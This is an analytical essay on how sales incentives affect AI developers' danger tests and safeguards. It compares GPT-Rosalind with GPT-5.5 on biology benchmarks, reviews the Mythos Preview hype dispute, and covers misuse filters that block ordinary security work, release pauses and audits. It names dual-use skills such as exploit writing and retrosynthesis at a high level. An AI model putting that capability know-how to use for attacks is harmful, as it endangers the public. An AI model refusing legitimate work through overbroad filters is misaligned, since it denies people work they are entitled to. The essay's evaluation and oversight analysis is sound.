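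Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-science research, said the company designed the first model to reason better in fields like biochemistry and genomics, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Yunyun Wang, who leads its life-science products, told R&D World that OpenAI tracks four areas, including laboratory assistance and troubleshooting. Three of the company's danger tests for biology also involve working out why an experiment failed.

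So the second premise needs restating. Uplift with biological weapons may still be a by-product, but it can now come from training on related skills that developers sell, as well as from general progress. Exploit writing improves in the same way when models are trained on coding.

### Almost a controlled experiment

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) provides the best evidence so far of how much this matters. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is GPT-5.5 with extra training on data related to "beneficial life sciences capability". OpenAI writes that the two models are comparable outside biology, so differences in general ability, which complicate most comparisons between models, should be small. The extra training did not specifically target virology or the creation of biological threats.

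| Test | Purpose | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work (Labwork Bench) | Product | 55.8% | 63.2% | +7.4 |
| Applied research (LifeSciBench) | Product | 58.8% | 63.4% | +4.6 |
| Medicinal chemistry | Product | 25.1% | 27.5% | +2.4 |
| Genomics | Product | 20.4% | 21.6% | +1.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Risk | 44.1% | 53.3% | +9.2 |
| Biorisk knowledge | Risk | 78.3% | 81.1% | +2.8 |
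| Protein binding | Risk | 0.4% | 3.1% | +2.7 |
| DNA design | Risk | 13.8% | 13.6% | −0.2 |
| ProtocolQA | Risk | 37.3% | 36.4% | −0.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Risk | 53.7% | 51.2% | −2.5 |

GPT‑Rosalind improved most at practical laboratory work, on both the product tests and the risk tests. Labwork Bench tests whether a model can tell how changes to a real laboratory procedure affected the result, and TroubleshootingBench tests whether it can tell what went wrong in such a procedure. OpenAI used the gain on the first to promote the model in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, and treated the second as a measure of danger. The model did not improve at virology. The simplest reading is that the training improved the dangerous skill closest to what customers want and did not affect the more distant skill, virology.

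GPT-5.5 Pro's scores fit this reading. Pro uses roughly ten times as much computing on each answer as GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the biology model. Pro scored 55.3% on virology, which was higher than Rosalind, and 49.6% on TroubleshootingBench, which was lower. Specialized training therefore helped more than the extra computing did on troubleshooting, but less on virology.

OpenAI writes that the biology model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology, but its tables show lower scores on three. The other two differences are tiny, one prompt out of 550 on DNA design and about one question out of 108 on ProtocolQA. OpenAI may reasonably have counted these as ties, but it should have said so.

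### Is the nine-point gain real?

TroubleshootingBench has only 156 questions. If each model answered every question once, and the two runs were independent, the size of the gain in standard errors would be

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}} = \frac{0.533 - 0.441}{0.056} \approx 1.6$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two scores and $n$ is the number of questions. Most researchers would want about 2 before they took a difference like this seriously. It is also the largest of six changes. If the training had done nothing at all, and all six tests were equally subject to chance, at least one of them would still show a gain this large about a quarter of the time.

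The assumptions behind the 1.6 are probably wrong, though. No whole number of correct answers out of 156 gives 53.31%, the exact score in OpenAI's table, so the company probably averaged several runs or gave partial credit. Both models also answered the same questions, some of which are harder for any model. If their results on each question have a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 2.3 standard errors. But the questions come in groups of three about the same procedure. If a model always got all three right or all three wrong, there would in effect be only 52 questions, and the gain would be less than one standard error.

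The lack of progress in virology is just as uncertain. With 350 questions, the number OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex, the same calculation gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. The argument depends on the contrast between troubleshooting and virology, which is 11.7 points, or about 1.7 standard errors.

The ProtocolQA result is harder to explain. This benchmark also tests whether models can fix laboratory procedures, so the score should have risen if the training had improved troubleshooting in general. Its errors are more glaring, so it may test a different skill. It may also not be sensitive enough to detect the difference, since GPT-5.5 Pro also scored about 37%. But the result does give some support to the view that the nine points are luck.

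The gain on Labwork Bench makes luck a less likely explanation. Labwork Bench is a separate test of nearly the same skill, and the biology model scored higher on it while writing slightly shorter answers. OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions, so outsiders can't calculate a standard error for the gain. The improvement in laboratory troubleshooting is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A nine-point gain would equal three standard errors on a test with about 530 questions.

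### Could the model simply refuse less?

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on vetting its customers. Some of the model's apparent gains over GPT-5.5 could therefore come from questions that GPT-5.5 refused to answer.

Fewer refusals probably don't explain much of the gain on TroubleshootingBench. If OpenAI counted refusals as failures, they would explain the whole gain only if GPT-5.5 had refused about 17% of the questions. The models in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex comparison refused fewer than 4% on this test, which would account for about two points. Refusals should also be more common in virology than in ordinary laboratory work, so removing them should have raised the virology score more, but that score fell. If OpenAI counted refusals as successes, as it does when judging thresholds, the real gain in troubleshooting is larger than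 the published one.

A refusal rate of 3% or 4% in GPT-5.5 would be roughly enough to explain the small gain in biorisk knowledge, and some earlier models refused far more of the questions on that test.

### Customers or easy checking?

Laboratory troubleshooting is in demand but slow to check, so it can help show whether demand or ease of checking better explains the rapid progress in cyber. Troubleshooting improved more in GPT-Rosalind-5.5 than anything else OpenAI measured, while DNA design, which software can score immediately, did not improve at all. This favors demand, but one upgrade with noisy scores is weak evidence.

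Money can also make laboratory skills easier to check. Labwork Bench uses records of what happened when someone changed a real procedure. A developer with enough of these records can grade a model's predictions without running new experiments. As sales to drug companies grow, developers will have more money for such data and better access to the laboratories that hold it. The slow checking that has held biology back may therefore be partly due to a lack of investment.

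Protein design may give the opposite result. OpenAI's November 24 announcement, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its general models bind to five targets. Computers can score much of this work, so fast progress in protein design would support the explanation that models improve faster on work that is easy to check.

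### When the danger test is the customer's problem

Protein binding was a danger test in June and a selling point by November. In the June test, a model sees five proteins and isn't told that only one binds to its target. If the test only requires naming the binder, picking one protein at random on each of four tries would succeed 59% of the time, which is above OpenAI's 50% level of concern. The models scored between 0% and 3.1%, so either they weren't guessing one protein at a time or the marking is stricter than that. A sudden rise in scores might at first mean only that a model had learned how to take the test.

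The danger tests for GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI published in October, overlap even more with commercial work. One is about whether AAV capsids will package properly. AAV is a virus that gene-therapy companies use to deliver treatments, and the capsid is its protein shell. Another is about SHP2, a protein that cancer-drug developers try to block. Paying customers have an obvious reason to want higher scores on both.

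Customers also bring better ways to draw out what a model can do. For the April launch, OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence would do. OpenAI also released a plugin that connects its models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Safety testers can use these methods too, and if they do, a low score on a biology test will be more reassuring than it was when few people had a reason to get the best out of a model.

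High scores on laboratory troubleshooting tests will become harder to interpret. Until recently, a jump in scores was unlikely to come from training on similar questions. Now a developer may have trained its model on thousands of them, and outsiders will have to ask whether the model can help with a procedure unlike any in those questions. Such help would matter because wrong advice was one of the reasons novices failed in the 2025 laboratory trial.

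Virology should stay closer to the old pattern for a while. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model a score of about 54% on SecureBio's virology test, and an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%. Both are general models. But general progress doesn't raise every biology score. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and highly specialized biology.

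If the argument is right, the next biology models should again outscore their general versions by more on laboratory troubleshooting than on virology. If virology scores rise just as much, training on ordinary biology carries over to dangerous biology more readily than the June results suggest, and sales would matter more for risk. This comparison will work only while the general models are not trained heavily on biology, and OpenAI has good reason to reuse its life-science data in its main models.

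### Why chemistry may be next

Drug design is largely chemistry, so growing sales to drug companies will also give developers a reason to train models in chemistry. OpenAI's medicinal chemistry test includes toxicity prediction and retrosynthesis, which means working backward from a molecule to a way of making it. Drug companies use toxicity predictions to discard harmful compounds, but the same predictions could help someone who wants to find a harmful compound. Retrosynthesis is useful for making harmful compounds as well as drugs.

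Specialists are training language models for this too. 凤凰网's *GPT-6登顶第一，AlphaFold之后最大震撼，成抗体预测最强AI* (2026) describes a method for training them in retrosynthesis, which the drug-design company Insilico Medicine published in August. Large gains may not need a specialized model, since organic chemistry was one of the areas where Anthropic's general-purpose Opus 5 improved most.

OpenAI's gains in chemistry have been small so far. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, up 2.4 points, and planning a synthesis is far from carrying one out safely. But models could improve at chemistry quickly, because software can check whether a proposed molecule is possible and compare a proposed route with known reactions. None of the six tests OpenAI used in June to judge biological and chemical danger was about chemistry. The first public sign of a jump in dangerous chemical ability may therefore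 be a higher medicinal chemistry score in an advertisement to drug companies.

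## Can a danger report be trusted when it also advertises the product?

In cybersecurity, warnings and advertisements already overlap. OpenAI's introduction of GPT-6 Astra reported that the model had reached the Critical level, which would interest both a security company looking for a supplier and a government worried about attacks. The finding may well be true, but OpenAI had something to gain from publishing it. A developer gains much less by announcing that its coding agent knows a lot of virology.

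### Who benefits from a high score?

The table gives the main motives in each domain, inferred from who pays and who objects rather than from documented cases of developers skewing results.

| Domain | Reasons to overstate | Reasons to understate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Security customers, press attention | Filters that annoy customers, government limits on release |
| Autonomous coding | High scores sell coding agents | Few, since no main framework has a separate threshold for it |
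| AI research | Impressing investors and recruits | Stronger safeguards, speed limits, public opposition |
| Biology | A reputation for caution, and lately drug companies | Filters, vetting, delayed launches |
| Chemistry | Drug companies | The same costs as biology, with even less outside checking |

Developers' motives when reporting cyber capabilities have become more mixed since the spring. According to CGTN (2026), concerns about Mythos Preview triggered a US executive order in June on government access to new models before their release. The commentator Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days the same month and then restricted OpenAI's. A developer that wants to avoid such restrictions has a reason to play down its next cyber result, even if a higher score would attract customers.

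In biology, a High rating has mostly been a disadvantage for developers. The disadvantage is fairly small for a general model, because few customers ask for help with dangerous viruses. That may partly explain why Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to add biology safeguards in 2025 without definitive evidence of danger. Caution can also benefit a developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way.

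Developers probably have the strongest motive to understate a model's danger when the capability is AI research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November, wanting a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Anthropic has repeatedly judged its models just short of its own threshold for AI research. Those judgments need more outside checking than its claims about hacking do, although the motive alone doesn't show that the judgments are wrong.

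### The Mythos Preview dispute

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 invited suspicion because it came with a 244-page document about a model that almost nobody could use. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that OpenAI promoted GPT-2 similarly in 2019. OpenAI withheld that model because it might produce disinformation and spam, and the world then adjusted to far better ones. The article allows that Anthropic's caution might be justified, but finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in it.

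The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play". Schneier suspected that OpenAI had then announced an equally frightening model to win back some attention. But in the same post Schneier accepted that the new models could write effective exploits without human help, and that people who were panicking were right about the problem, if not about its timing. Schneier doubted that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws, because the security company Aisle had found the same ones with older, cheaper models.

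Four days later, Schneier was more sympathetic. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), which Schneier wrote with David Lie, calls the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness". Its main complaint is that Anthropic had released a "highlight reel". Security contractors had checked the model's severity ratings in 198 cases and agreed with 89% of them. A random sample of that size would be accurate to within about four points, but Schneier and Lie wanted to know how often the model had reported flaws in sound code, which Anthropic had not published.

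By June, Schneier had become more critical again. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier called the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws "just not true", and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. A reader replied that without the missing data, Schneier couldn't know the idea was false either. Schneier also found it odd that software makers had patched so few of the reported flaws. That complaint no longer holds up well, since by November they were fixing far more flaws than before.

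Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of language models, was milder in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* He guessed that the danger was "probably not as bad as they say" but credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint". The essay's harshest lines, including one about planting "seeds in the hype garden", come from friends he quotes. One friend argued that governments should oversee releases because outsiders can't tell real concern from fearmongering used as marketing.

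In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest case that nothing dramatic had happened. He noted that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known flaws in a 2024 study, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 unknown ones. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport considered solid incremental progress. He advised readers to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until somebody independent has checked them.

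CyberGym can't support much of this argument because it doesn't test whether a model can take control of a program. Even so, Mythos Preview failed about half as many CyberGym tasks as Opus 4.6.

Aisle's experiment also shows less than the critics concluded from it. Newport presented it as two separate findings, one from the Aisle researcher Stanislav Fort and one from the head of the AI company Hugging Face. A reader pointed out that the head of Hugging Face was only passing on Fort's result. The reader also quoted Aisle's own report, which said that Aisle had given the models the flawed piece of code directly, often with hints, and described the results as an upper bound on what they would achieve by themselves. All eight models found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system this way, but someone searching a whole operating system doesn't know which piece of code to give them. Aisle has its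 own system for finding flaws, so it had a commercial interest in the answer too.

AISI, a government body with no model to sell, described Mythos Preview as a step up over earlier models. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles; before April 2025, no model had solved any at that level. In the simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI had built the simulation itself, which counts against Newport's suggestion that Mythos Preview might be Opus 4.6 tuned to a handful of benchmarks. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The simulation also didn't test whether the model could find new flaws in good code, which was the claim Schneier rejected.

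Anthropic was right about exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in later tests, and Schneier had accepted from the start that there was a gain. Neither side has proved its case about finding flaws.

### Did holding the model back cost much?

An obvious reply to the charge of marketing is that Anthropic gave up sales. How convincing this is depends on how much it gave up. Suppose a company cares only about money. Let *S* be the sales it loses by holding a model back, *G* its gain from the publicity, and *H* the damage to itself that it avoids if the model really is dangerous. With a dangerous model, it holds back if *G* + *H* is greater than *S*. With a harmless one, it will pretend and hold back if *G* alone is greater than *S*. Holding back therefore distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one only when

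$$G < S < G + H$$

If the lost sales are smaller than the value of the publicity, even a company with a harmless model would hold it back.

The DeepLearning.AI article argues that *S* was small, because Anthropic had little to lose by creating a buzz while it prepared a commercial version, as long as Mythos Preview was better than its competitors. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders, included Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits, or about $2 million each if shared equally, to use the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they introduced the model to some of the largest potential customers. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

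Much of the revenue was also delayed rather than lost. In June, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with dual-use cyber work blocked. In August, business customers could start paying to have Mythos 5 scan their code. The delay still cost Anthropic some revenue because prices have fallen quickly. Mythos 5.2 costs less than a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did, so Anthropic gave up general sales in the months when it could have charged the most.

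So the restricted release is some evidence that Anthropic believed its own warning, but it is weaker evidence than the outside tests.

### When safeguards block ordinary work

Safeguards against biological weapons rarely hinder customers, because few people have an ordinary reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily. Biologists are the main exception, and OpenAI handles this by vetting customers for GPT-Rosalind. But cyber safeguards interfere with everyday programming. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be a programmer's first step in repairing the code or a criminal's in attacking it. OpenAI acknowledged that such restrictions had made good-faith work harder, and warned that its new filters might affect developers while it was still adjusting the system.

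Suppose 5% of requests to a coding agent are about cybersecurity and 0.05% are about dangerous biology, and one in a thousand of each is malicious. If the developer blocks both subjects completely, it turns away a hundred times as many honest requests in cybersecurity as in biology. A developer under commercial pressure will therefore want narrower filters for cybersecurity, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.

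Developers also try to verify who is using their models. OpenAI's program gives more access to users whose identity it can check, and invites some security teams to apply for even more permissive models. OpenAI still prohibits vetted users from stealing data, creating malware or running unauthorized tests. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly relaxes the filters on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved organizations.

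Another approach is to sell a model's results without giving customers the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. Claude Security customers can have Mythos 5 scan a project and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic says the service is for code the customer owns. But a dishonest customer could presumably submit someone else's open-source project and use the list of unpatched flaws to help an attack.

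Anthropic sends some risky requests to a weaker model, including requests from Fable 5 users for core work on frontier AI models. This probably loses Anthropic fewer customers than refusing would, because users still get an answer. But anyone who tests the public product on AI research may partly be measuring the weaker model.

A developer could also try to make the model itself worse at hacking, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7, though it hasn't published a comparison showing how much less useful this made the model to customers. Opus 5 improved overall and still got much better at writing exploits, which suggests that merely avoiding cyber tasks in training preserves general ability but does little to limit hacking skill. Removing the skill would probably reduce the model's usefulness much more, because a model that can't reason about memory errors can't repair them either. In biology, a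 developer can leave out training material at little commercial cost, but OpenAI's results with gpt-oss suggest that this may not lower biology scores much.

### A pause on new releases

In the essay, published on November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches. The company had found that its filters for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The passage doesn't specify whether the filters fell short in cyber, biology or both. Even so, the delays are good evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety ahead of sales. OpenAI's response to its Astra alarm in August was also costly, but the model was on sale by the end of September.

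Some news reports treated this pause and a separate delay in training as one event. Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted this. According to Nolan, the company is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, which means giving up work they would otherwise have done on future products.

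Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. For any company worth more than about 1.7 times its annual revenue, a 7% rise is worth more than six weeks of revenue. The shares may have risen for other reasons, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of anyone's motives. But if investors reward restraint, *G* is large, and a pause is weaker evidence that the danger is real.

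Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue many times for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that it doesn't always, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

The training delay may not achieve much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, largely because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The estimate doesn't cover the release pause, which is meant to keep a finished model away from criminals until the filters improve. The pause's benefit depends on how long it lasts and on whether another company releases an equally capable model in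 the meantime.

### Who checks the developers?

Government testers don't profit from high or low scores, but they depend on developers for access. AISI at first had only an early version of Mythos Preview.

The US order of June 2 gives the government 30 days with a new model before release. CGTN reports that an early draft allowed up to 90 days and that companies had wanted 14. Thirty days is long enough for a hacking test that a model can finish in hours, but too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in 2025. The order also focuses more on cybersecurity. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes the order's call to modernize information systems and "harden them against external threats".

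The public also sees more of the cyber results, because AISI publishes detailed scores for hacking while its chemical and biological team shares findings directly with companies and officials. There are good reasons to keep findings about weapons private, but doing so makes outside checking less visible for the capabilities developers have reason to keep quiet about than for those they have reason to boast about.

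Private auditors are due to start soon. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal risk reviews, outside audits and board oversight. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said each board would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

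*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have to hire their auditors by December 31, before standards on internal controls are due in January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there are no penalties for missing the deadline. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the deal as "police yourselves". An auditor that a company selects and pays also has a reason to keep that company happy.

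Illinois will go further with a state law that requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. At the current pace, developers will release several more generations of models before the first audits.

Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, what Amodei calls "employee-like access". This access could reveal much more than a test of a finished model, because evaluators can see how a company trained it and what its staff think of it. But the public may not learn what the evaluators find, since Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's assessment of its AI research.

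None of these arrangements appears to treat a capability differently because developers sell it. The June order focuses on cyber capabilities because they endanger computer systems, and the audit requirements depend on who the developer is. An auditor could check whether a company trained its model for a danger test, or whether it put as much effort into its biology tests as into its launch benchmarks, but press accounts of the Accord don't mention a requirement to check either.

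Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI research is the closest thing to a special rule for a marketed capability. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The rule would restrict the capability's most important user, the developer itself, even if its own danger tests were reassuring. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds the 14-day offer. Lifland is more positive about the offer, partly because it would give a developer practice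 at waiting.
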